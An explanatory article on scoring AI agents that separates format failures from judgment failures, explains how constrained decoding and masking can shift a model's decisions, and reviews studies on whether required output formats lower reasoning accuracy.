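# Telling format failures from judgment failures in evaluations of AI agents

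## How an agent's decision becomes a score, and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls tools, such as a database search or a payment function, reads the results, and chooses what to do next. Companies and researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring the attempts, usually with a program, since one evaluation can include thousands of attempts. The program requires text in a particular form. An agent can therefore fail by making a wrong decision (a judgment failure) or by producing output that breaks the required syntax or structure, whatever decision it expresses (a format failure). One output can contain both failures.

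### From decision to score

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a kettle that cost 40 dollars and arrived twelve days ago. Shop policy allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery, so the right decision is to approve a 40-dollar refund.

A scaffold is the program that passes messages to the model, runs its tool calls and collects its answer. Here, it gives the model the customer's message, the policy and a list of tools. The model first calls a lookup tool, and the scaffold returns the order's price and delivery date, which completes the information the model needs to decide. The tool for announcing the decision, `decide_refund`, has a schema, a formal description of the fields and types a call must have. This schema requires an `order_id` (text), a `decision` (either "approve" or "deny") and an `amount` (a number in dollars, zero for a denial). Such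 schemas are common. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which specifies a standard for connecting models to tools, requires every tool to have a name and an input schema.

The model then writes its call:

```
{"name": "decide_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A17", "decision": "approve", "amount": 40}}
```

A parser, the part of the scaffold that turns text into data, reads the call and checks it against the schema. If the call passes, the scaffold executes the tool and the payment system sends the customer 40 dollars. A grader, which is a program or judge, then gives the verdict on the run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of the run with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A grader can examine either.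 The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation. In the kettle example, a grader might check the arguments of the call, the entry in the payment database, or both. The score is the share of tasks that pass.

A call that the parser rejects does not always end the run. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a "protocol error", which the client program may pass on to the model but need not. An invalid argument, such as a date in the wrong format, produces a "tool execution error", which the client should pass on so that the model can correct itself. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, which documents the standard's TypeScript software, describes a protocol error as one that never reaches the model. The same mistake may therefore lead to a retry in one scaffold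 and a failed task in another, even if the agent's judgment is the same in both.

### Four combinations

Form and decision vary independently, which gives four cases. The table shows only the arguments of the call.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Well formed** | `{"order_id": "A17", "decision": "approve", "amount": 40}` <br> Correct output | `{"order_id": "A17", "decision": "deny", "amount": 0}` <br> Judgment failure (a wrong-but-valid output) |
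| **Malformed** | `{"order_id": "A17", "decision": "approve", "amount": 40` <br> Format failure | `{"order_id": "A17", "decision": "deny", "amount": 0` <br> Format failure and judgment failure |

Both malformed outputs lack the closing brace, so a parser that requires it will reject both. The parser accepts the wrong but valid output, the tool runs, and the customer does not get her money. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema as the model writes, can prevent the malformed outputs in the bottom row, but it does not check whether a decision is right.

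To place an output in the table, someone who knows the task reads it and determines which decision the agent meant and whether that decision was right. The missing brace doesn't affect either of these. The reader has to work out the intended decision from what the agent wrote, without seeing the answer key, because someone who knows the correct decision can easily read it into a garbled output. If the reader can't tell which decision the agent meant, the evaluator should record a format failure and an undetermined decision.

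### Boundary cases

Suppose the agent writes `"amount": "40"`, a number as text. Whether this is a failure depends on the parser. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types, accepts the text "123" as an integer by default but rejects it in strict mode, according to its *strict mode* documentation. If the evaluation enforces the number type, it should record a format failure and judge the decision as if the agent had written 40. Similarly, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, models wrote "39 + 51 = 90" in a space meant for a single integer, though the answer is clearly 90. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of a type violation where the amount is "lots". A parser that rejects "40" for not being a number rejects "lots" too, but "lots" doesn't identify a sum, so that decision stays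 undetermined.

A missing required field is harder to score. The rule is to fill it only with something the agent stated or plainly implied. If the call lacks `order_id` but the agent has looked up only order A17, the meaning is clear and the failure is only one of format. If the call approves a refund but lacks `amount`, and the agent never mentioned one, the decision is undetermined. If the agent also never looked up the order, it approved the refund without knowing the price or delivery date, which is a judgment failure in addition to the format failure.

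Published error counts rarely separate format failures from judgment failures. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle tool-calling errors, puts omitted and irrelevant fields under one label and traces them to misunderstanding the task or forgetting what the tool requires. Misunderstanding the task sounds like a judgment failure, while forgetting the requirements sounds like a format failure. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests agents on unfamiliar tools, MiniMax-M2 made 13.4 calls per task with a required parameter missing at the hardest of four levels. GPT-5 made 8.7 at the second level, while Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 0.3. The paper attributes the first two models' errors to failing to list all the parameters as schemas grow complex. That may well be right, but the count would be the same if the models had never found out the values.

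A call to a nonexistent tool is always a format failure. The evaluator can usually tell from the name whether it is also a judgment failure. `refund_decision`, with the three correct arguments, can only mean `decide_refund`, so the decision is right. `charge_supplier` refers to an action that the shop never offered and the task did not call for, so the decision is wrong too. If the name could stand for several of the offered tools, the decision is undetermined. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* puts a fabricated `wipe_disk` and a near-miss `read_files` in the same class, which makes sense for a gate that must block both, but an evaluator needs to distinguish them. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) makes a more useful distinction between a plausible invented name, which follows naming habits from the model's training, and the choice of an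 existing but wrong tool, such as a text message when the user asked for an email.

The last case is a valid field with a wrong value, say `"amount": 400`. It counts as a judgment failure, even if the cause was a copying slip, because the output states a definite decision and the decision is wrong. But if the schema had not said that amounts are in dollars, and the agent had written 4000 and meant cents, the fault would lie with the task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness (the program that runs the test) rather than from a lack of capability.

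Wrong values are also the hardest errors for ordinary software to catch. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sorted the tool calls of 18 models into seven outcomes, from unparseable output to fully correct. They note that code can detect some types of error and constrained decoding can prevent some, but that plausible wrong values and unnecessary calls are difficult to detect with these methods. Not every benchmark separates wrong values from wrong types. *Live API-Bench* (2025) labels both "value error". Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ToolMATH*, a benchmark of mathematical problems solved with tools, use "wrong parameter value" only where the argument types satisfy the schema. Comparing error tables from two benchmarks therefore requires checking how each one defines its errors.

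Sometimes an agent's reasoning disagrees with its call. For example, it works out that the customer is owed 40 dollars and then writes "deny". *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this an action mismatch. The evaluator should judge the call, because that is what the shop acts on, and record the run as a judgment failure with a note about the mismatch. A reader can use the reasoning to interpret an unclear call, but should not use it to overrule a clear one.

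### Outcomes that fit no cell

Some runs produce no output that belongs in the table, or go wrong for reasons outside the agent.

In a *refusal in prose*, the agent replies with a sentence and makes no tool call. If the sentence is "You are not entitled to a refund", the decision is clear and the output belongs in the malformed, wrong-decision cell. If it is "I can't help with payments", the agent has declined the task, and the evaluator should record a refusal. The agent may also give up. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the result of an agent's first tool call with an error, such as a timeout, and checked whether the agent recovered. One small model failed 808 of these tests. In 380 of those failures it wrote only text, often saying that the tool had failed and the user should try later.

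If a model reaches its token limit halfway through a call, the cut-off output looks malformed, but the cause is the limit the evaluator set. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) uses a single label, "invalid action", for output in the wrong format and output over the limit. Logging the two separately is better, since a larger limit might fix cut-off output but would not fix a wrong format.

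A run ends in *no answer* when the agent uses up its steps or time without deciding. Choi and colleagues allow 16 steps and 120 seconds per question, and count a run as "no answer" if it ends without a final answer in the valid format. That definition also includes runs where the agent reached the right number but wrote it on the wrong kind of line. To separate format failures from judgment failures, "no answer" should cover only runs in which a reader can't find an answer either.

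*Tool or environment error.* The agent writes a correct call, but the payment system is down. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) argues for separating infrastructure faults from reasoning errors, though its "system-level" group also includes tool calls that fail to parse, which are the agent's own mistakes. The evaluator can still judge how the agent responds to the error, because that is a new decision.

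*Grader failure* occurs when the grader marks a correct run wrong or an incorrect run right. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after bug fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, so the grader accounts for only part of the gain. *PluginEval* (2026), a function-calling benchmark, records judge failures separately but still counts them among the agent's failed queries.

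### What one pass/fail number hides

Two agents each handle 100 refund requests for a shop, and every request should be approved. The first agent denies 20 of them in valid syntax. The second approves all 100 but omits the closing brace in 20 of its outputs. A strict score, which counts every malformed output as wrong, is 80% for both. A lenient score, which uses the intended answer whenever a person or program can recover it from a malformed output, is 80% for the first and 100% for the second. The shop might only need to change the parser to use the second agent, but it would have to change the first agent's decisions or not use it.

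This happens in real evaluations, and it can reverse a ranking. In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) tested models on 200 reasoning tasks. For 167 of them, an extractor (a program that reads the intended answer out of an output) looked for a line beginning with "ANSWER". When the prompt included a written procedure for the task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.0%, while a small Qwen model that Strozzi had fine-tuned on answers in that format scored 82.5%. Strozzi then had a language model judge the same responses for their content. The small model rose to 91.5%, and Haiku rose to 98.5% because it had been giving right answers in ordinary prose. A second judge from a different developer put Haiku at 97.5%, so its higher score did not depend on one judge.

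A score can also improve while the kind of failure changes. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their small model on disturbed tool data, and its failures after injected errors fell from 808 to 702. The share of those failures in which it made no call fell from 47% to 34%. These figures imply that the number of wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. This is a good trade for a tool that reads the weather, but it might not be for one that pays out money.

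A pass can also mislead. Suppose the kettle had arrived 90 days ago, so the agent should have denied the refund, but it wrote an approval without the closing brace. Only the syntax error stops the payment. A grader that checks only whether the database shows a refund will pass the run, even though the agent made the wrong decision.

A table of error types doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Live API-Bench* runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first error, so a call with an invented function name never has its values checked. Format errors come early in that order, so they can hide judgment errors.

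### When the format is the skill

Format failures still matter, because a payment system cannot act on a well-reasoned paragraph. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), a study of environmental life-cycle assessment, points out that a deviation a human reader barely notices can matter much more inside a data-processing system. The strict score is the right one for judging whether this agent will work in this shop's software as it stands. Some evaluations measure formatting skill directly. In *ReFormBench* (2026), graders mark an answer only on whether it meets the stated format requirements.

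Format compliance does seem to be a separate skill. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) measured it before repairing any outputs. When the models worked through one paper at a time, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters broke the format in 65% of outputs, a Qwen model with 122 billion did so in 42%, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, never did. The most common fault was trivial, with models using a heading such as "result" or "data" where the prompt had asked for "answers". Format compliance was unrelated to how well the models extracted the evidence once the outputs had been repaired.

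## How constrained decoding forces output to be valid

Constrained decoding works inside the loop in which a model generates its text, and it can prevent faults such as the missing brace in the refund call.

### Generating and masking tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can write, usually has tens of thousands of entries. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The generation program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The program can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable token (greedy decoding).

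Constrained decoding adds a step before each pick. A parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, which is called renormalization:

```
q(x | text so far) = p(x | text so far) × a(x) / Z
```

Here p is the model's probability for token x before masking, and q is the probability after masking. a(x) is 1 if the grammar allows x at this point and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of p over the allowed tokens.

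Suppose the agent in the kettle example has written `"amount": ` and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to `40`, 0.1 to `400` and 0.4 to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "40". The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities sum to Z = 0.6, and dividing by Z raises `40` to 0.83 and `400` to 0.17. The type error is now impossible, but the wrong amount has also become more likely.

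The program has to find the allowed tokens quickly because it does so at every step. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) turned the required pattern into a finite-state machine, which reads text character by character and moves between a fixed set of states. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model writes ".2", the number has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. The allowed tokens depend only on the current state, so the program can list them for every state in advance and look them up during generation. Willard and Louf published the method in the open-source library Outlines.

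A JSON object can contain other objects to any depth, and a finite-state machine can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting, and its parser keeps a stack of whatever is still open. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) defines grammar-constrained decoding as masking every token that provably leads outside the grammar. This is hard to do correctly because one token may end a field name and begin the next symbol. The paper also reports that some published implementations masked tokens they should have allowed. If such an error blocked the right answer, an evaluator would see only a valid output and no sign of the error.

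### Asking for a format and enforcing one

Evaluators use the phrase "structured output" for three arrangements with different guarantees. The simplest is a request in the prompt, such as "reply in JSON with these fields", which still lets the model generate any token. In JSON mode, the model provider ensures that the output is valid JSON, but not that it has the right fields. With schema or grammar enforcement, the decoding program masks every token that would violate the schema or grammar.

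| | What it guarantees | An error that can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Request in the prompt** | Nothing | `{"order_id": "A17", "decision": "approve", "amount": 40` |
| **JSON mode** | Valid JSON | `{"order": "A17", "refund": "yes"}` |
| **Schema enforcement** | Valid JSON with the required fields and types | `{"order_id": "A17", "decision": "approve", "amount": 400}` |

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model scored below 40% on the company's test of complex schemas. Training brought a newer model, GPT-4o, to 93%, and adding masking brought it to 100%.

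Enforced output can still break the schema. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists safety refusals and responses that reach the token limit. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, explained that failures under enforcement are rarer but more catastrophic, because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. For example, if the schema allows a list of any length, the model could keep adding items until it reaches the token limit. An evaluator who sees only the cut-off text might raise the limit, which would not help.

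Enforcement requires access to the token probabilities, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can therefore apply any grammar, while those who use a company's API can enforce only the formats it supports. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick could enforce JSON but not XML, Markdown or LaTeX when they tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast for *The Format Tax* (2026).

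Enforcement also doesn't replace asking for the format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues left out the condition with a mask but no format information in the prompt because it produced incoherent output. Most experiments that compare enforcement with free text therefore change both the prompt and the mask. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss they found to the prompt.

### How masking shifts probabilities

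A mask allows any token that can lead to a valid output, even if the model is unlikely to produce one after that token. This can distort the results badly.

Suppose the kettle arrived 90 days ago, so the right decision is "deny". The schema allows only "approve" and "deny". The model gives probability 0.9 to the token `ap` and 0.1 to the token `deny`. After `ap`, it has a 99% chance of continuing with "ply store credit", which the schema doesn't allow, and a 1% chance of continuing with "prove". After `deny`, it always finishes the call correctly.

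The mask allows both first tokens, because each can begin a valid value. The program picks `ap` 90% of the time. At the next step, the mask removes the continuation for store credit, leaving only `prove`. The agent therefore approves the refund in 90% of runs, although without the mask the model would hardly ever have written "approve".

For comparison, suppose the evaluator let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs, which is called conditioning on validity. The model writes "approve" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "deny" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Valid outputs have a total probability of 0.109, so approvals make up 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of them. Masking gives 90% approvals with the same model, prompt and schema. Greedy decoding doesn't avoid the problem, because it would take `ap` every time and approve every refund.

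Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open-weight model, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and every five-digit string that begins with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model gave 0 and 1 similar probabilities as the first digit, and after a 0, the grammar allowed only 00000.

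This grammar is an extreme case. If a schema forbids only continuations that the model would rarely write, Z stays close to 1 at every step and masking changes little. The risk is greatest when the schema excludes what the model would most likely have written, such as a third option besides "approve" and "deny".

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of producing valid outputs in the proportions that conditioning would give. The exact rule is close to the masking formula:

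```
q(x | text so far) ∝ p(x | text so far) × c(text so far + x)
```

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The factor c, which Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality, is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it wrote without constraints from this point. In the refund example, c is 0.01 after `ap` and 1 after `deny`, which gives the 8% above. Ordinary masking treats every c above zero as 1.

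Nobody can compute c exactly for a real model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Rejection sampling avoids the computation by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs until a valid one appears. It is exact, but it takes about nine attempts on average in the refund example and far more when valid outputs are rare.

Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and learns from each output it samples. After the first output that begins with `ap`, it has the information that 99% of the probability at the next step was on forbidden tokens, so it lowers its estimate of c for `ap` from 1 to 0.01. The next sample is then drawn with the right probabilities. In a real grammar, the forbidden continuations may be many tokens later and in many places. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024)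 explains that ASAp then slows down because it has to encounter each error before it can correct for it. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

Sampling closer to the model's distribution also doesn't reliably produce more correct answers. Park and colleagues took 2,000 samples with each method on a set of programming and parsing problems. On one problem, ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because masking's distortion favored the most likely outcome. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems. The correction restores the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs, so it can help only to the extent that those probabilities favor correct answers.

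Newer methods need less computation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints for a grammar, noted which were valid, and trained a small model to estimate c from the parser's state and the candidate token. On 14 grammars for small logic programs, the resulting distribution was on average four to five times closer to the target than under masking, at nearly the same speed. On a full grammar for the database language SQL, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample, while the new method took three to four seconds. Özgü and colleagues measured closeness to the model's distribution, not whether the answers were right.

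Another approach is to train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning and scored about 0.55 on one of its tasks. On that task, greedy decoding scored 0.34. None of the sampling corrections the paper compared did meaningfully better than that, and one scored 0.24. For evaluators, these methods are mainly a reason to record which decoding method a test used, since two programs that enforce the same schema may produce different decisions.

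### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Given these distortions, it may seem surprising that masking can be proved harmless. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it cannot lower accuracy if certain conditions hold:

- The prompt and the expected format are the same with and without the mask.
- The model has already written its reasoning, and that reasoning is identical in both cases. The mask applies only to the answer.
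- The grammar allows the correct answer.
- The grader counts an answer it can't read as wrong.

They also assume that the mask always leaves at least one token with a positive probability, since otherwise generation could not continue.

The proof is short. Without a mask, the probability of writing the correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a mask, the program divides each of these by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step:

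```
P(correct, masked) = P(correct, unmasked) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

The grammar allows the correct answer, so the mask never removes any of its tokens. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the answer's probability. If the mask removes a token with positive probability at any step, the answer's probability rises, as in the first example, where `40` went from 0.5 to 0.83. Under greedy decoding, which Nguyen and colleagues used in most of their experiments, if the model would have written the correct answer without a mask, each of its tokens was already the top choice and remains so with the mask, so the output doesn't change.

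The proof guarantees little, because its inequality applies to every valid output, including the wrong ones. It also covers the refund example with the store credit, where the correct decision was "deny". The model writes "deny" in 10% of runs with or without the mask, so accuracy does not fall, but the mask raises wrong approvals from 0.9% of runs to 90%. The shop now pays refunds in runs where the parser would otherwise have rejected the store credit and no money would have moved.

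These conditions can fail in practice. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off code in a chat. If the grader accepts fenced answers but the schema forbids them, the mask may remove correct answers that would have counted, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee then fails. A parser bug that blocks valid tokens has the same effect. If the constraint also covers the reasoning, it may exclude good reasoning along with bad, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect on accuracy is indeterminate. Because the proof assumes a fixed prompt, it doesn't cover what a model loses when the prompt asks for JSON instead of free text.

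The condition about unreadable answers needs the most care because it compares masking with the strict score. Suppose that without a mask, 30% of a model's outputs are right and valid, 50% are right but malformed, and 20% are wrong and valid. The strict score is 0.3 and the lenient score is 0.8. If masking amounts to conditioning on validity, accuracy under the mask is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. This is double the strict score, as the proof permits, but still well below the 0.8 share of right decisions the model made without the mask. The share of outputs that are valid but wrong also doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4.

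Real masking may not give an accuracy of 0.6. If the malformed outputs lack only a closing brace, the mask forces the model to write the brace after it has already written its decision, so the decision doesn't change and accuracy is 0.8. If the fault comes before the decision, the mask can change what the model writes next, as it did with the store credit. By the inequality in the proof, masking can't reduce the share of right and valid outputs below 0.3 or the share of wrong and valid outputs below 0.2. Accuracy therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.8 as long as every run finishes. An evaluator with only the masked outputs can't tell how many of the wrong decisions the model would also have made in free text.

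A schema can also help with the task itself. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a model had to join the last letters of four names. It listed them correctly as a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". When the schema required exactly four letters, it wrote "aady". That help is useful in a product, but in an evaluation it means that whoever wrote the schema is partly responsible for the correct answer.

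### What a model can compute without room to reason

The proof takes the model's reasoning as given. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the grammar leaves no room for that reasoning, using grammars that allow only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no".

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes its whole input in parallel. The model therefore performs a fixed number of sequential steps to produce one token, however long the input is. It can perform more steps only by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must reach its answer within the steps for a single token. Banerjee and colleagues prove that under any finite grammar, such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth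 circuits whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on.

Their example of a problem believed to lie outside this class is deciding whether one point in a network of one-way connections can be reached from another. A person would follow the connections one at a time, and a larger network may require more steps. Unless TC⁰ equals a class called NL, which researchers consider very unlikely, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for networks of every size if it may write only "yes" or "no". Some model can if it may write enough intermediate tokens first. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the restriction disappears if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer, even if the answer must still follow the original grammar.

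This does not contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which compares two ways of writing an answer after the same reasoning, because Banerjee and colleagues compare a model that can reason in writing with one that can't. Their theorem would cover the refund schema if the schema limited order numbers and amounts to a fixed length and the agent had to write the call immediately. But the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and does not give a size at which a particular model starts to fail. Comparing twelve days with a limit of 30 is a small problem that a model may well get right without writing anything down. Banerjee and colleagues also leave open whether the theorem extends to grammars that allow infinitely many outputs, which include the grammar of any schema with a text field of unlimited length.

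## Whether requiring a format makes a model reason worse

Before deciding how to enforce a format such as JSON, an evaluator has to decide whether to require one or accept free text. The format penalty is the accuracy a model loses when it has to answer in a required format instead of free text on the same questions. If the penalty is large, some of the judgment failures in a test come from the test's output rules, and a reader of the outputs can't tell which ones. Published estimates range from losses of more than 60 percentage points to substantial gains. Much of that range comes from differences in what the experiments held fixed.

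### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both conditions should use the same questions, and the analysis should compare the answers question by question. Suppose a model answers a set of questions in free text and again in JSON, and on 13 of them exactly one of the two answers is right. If the format made no difference, free text should be right on about half of those 13 and JSON on the rest. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so a 10 to 3 split in favor of free text would be weak evidence that requiring JSON reduced accuracy. This calculation is McNemar's test, which several of the studies below use.

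The prompts should differ only in format. They need the same task description, number of worked examples and advice on how to solve the problem. A perfect match is impossible because describing the required format makes the prompt longer.

The model also needs the same opportunity to reason with or without the required format. It writes its output in order, so a schema that puts the `answer` field before the `reasoning` field makes it answer first and justify the answer afterwards. A token limit can also restrict reasoning, since field names, quotation marks and brackets use up tokens that the model could have used to work on the problem.

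The extractor has to work equally well on free-form and formatted output. If it finds the number in a sentence but misses it in a JSON object inside a code fence, the experiment will count the extractor's failures as reasoning errors.

The result also depends on what the experiment changes. Comparing free text with a request for JSON measures any loss in performance from requesting the format, while comparing the same JSON request with and without a mask measures the effect of constrained decoding. Several of the papers that seem to contradict each other made different comparisons.

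### The first measurements and the reply

The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that format restrictions significantly reduced models' reasoning ability. They tested five models of that period on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. They compared free text with JSON mode, a format request in the prompt, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. Each schema had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. They averaged results over nine variants of the prompt and used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers.

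The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, when the prompt asked for JSON but no mask enforced it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Accuracy in JSON, no schema given | Accuracy in JSON with a schema | JSON outputs that failed to parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
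| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses. Results for two models support this. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points although nearly all its outputs parsed. On Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of several names, 0.15% of Llama 3's JSON outputs failed to parse, but its accuracy was 38 points lower than in free text. The conclusion fits Claude 3 Haiku poorly. That model lost 63 points on GSM8K, where 60% of its JSON outputs failed to parse, so most of its loss may be format failure. When the researchers had Claude 3 Haiku repair the broken outputs, scores in JSON and YAML rose.

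The JSON mode results have a different problem. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON mode response. The test therefore compared working through the names before answering with guessing first and explaining afterward. The drop in accuracy is real for anyone who uses that setup, but it comes from answering before reasoning, which a different field order might have avoided.

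Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with full schema enforcement. Its accuracy was lower than in free text on GSM8K (91.7% versus 94.6%) and on a task about tracking shuffled objects (81.8% versus 82.9%), but higher on Last Letter (86.1% versus 83.1%). Each difference is smaller than the standard deviation between prompt variants in free text. JSON mode, which doesn't enforce the fields, scored lower than schema enforcement on all three tasks.

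Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which sells software for structured generation and so has a commercial interest in the answer. But his criticism of the prompts is easy to check and hard to dismiss. One JSON mode prompt for Last Letter contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields, so a person couldn't have known what to write either.

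Kurt also compared three extractors on the same free-text answers, which Llama 3 had given to one of the Last Letter prompts. A strict search pattern scored 35% of them as correct, Claude 3 Haiku 57%, and a looser set of patterns that Kurt wrote by hand 61%. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E". Changing only the extractor moved the score by 26 points, about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo lost on GSM8K.

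In Kurt's own run with Llama 3, structured generation scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. He concludes that it improves performance, but the evidence is thin. The Last Letter test set has 150 questions, so a difference of four points is six questions. His schema also required exactly four capital letters, which gives away part of the answer. Both Last Letter figures come from the same JSON prompt, with and without a mask, so they measure the effect of constrained decoding, not any loss from requiring the format. His run does establish that a prompt with the field names and a worked example raises Llama 3's score from below 10%, as he reads the original chart, to above 70%.

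*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) reports mixed results from an independent test. Structured outputs lowered GPT-4o mini's performance on some tasks, while the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

### The request and the mask

Lee and colleagues made both comparisons in one experiment. They tested ten models, six of them open-weight with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The models answered in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The researchers gave credit for a right answer even if it broke the format, so their figures are lenient scores.

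For the open-weight models, a paired test on each of 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method showed a significant loss in 72 and a significant gain in 4. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant results. The losses were clearest in mathematics. Only 7 of the 48 combinations on GPQA were significant, but GPQA has 198 questions while the other two sets have 500 each, so the test was less likely to detect a loss of the same size.

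To find the source of the effect, Lee and colleagues tested the same format request with and without a mask in 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those it was already present with the request alone. Across all their prompts, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with the mask added. On these averages, the request lowered accuracy by about four points and the mask by less than two.

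One exception to the averages matters for agents, which mostly write JSON. On the mathematics problems in JSON, adding the mask nearly doubled the loss for three of the six models. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points with the request alone and 12.7 with both the request and the mask. SmolLM3, the smallest model, lost 11.9 and 22.8.

Lee and colleagues point to output length to explain why merely requesting a format would lower accuracy. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs, the structured output was shorter than the free-text one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free text became wrong in the structured output least often when the two lengths were similar, and more than 40% of the time when they differed most. This suggests that the request makes models reason less, or differently, but doesn't prove it, because hard questions may both produce outputs of very different lengths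 and be easier to get wrong on a second try.

The extractor also distorted this study at first. When a program compared the mathematics answers with the key, the average loss on MATH-500 was 10.1 points. The program missed correct answers, such as "10%" where the key had 10, and did so more often in structured outputs. With a language model as the judge, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss was due to grader failure.

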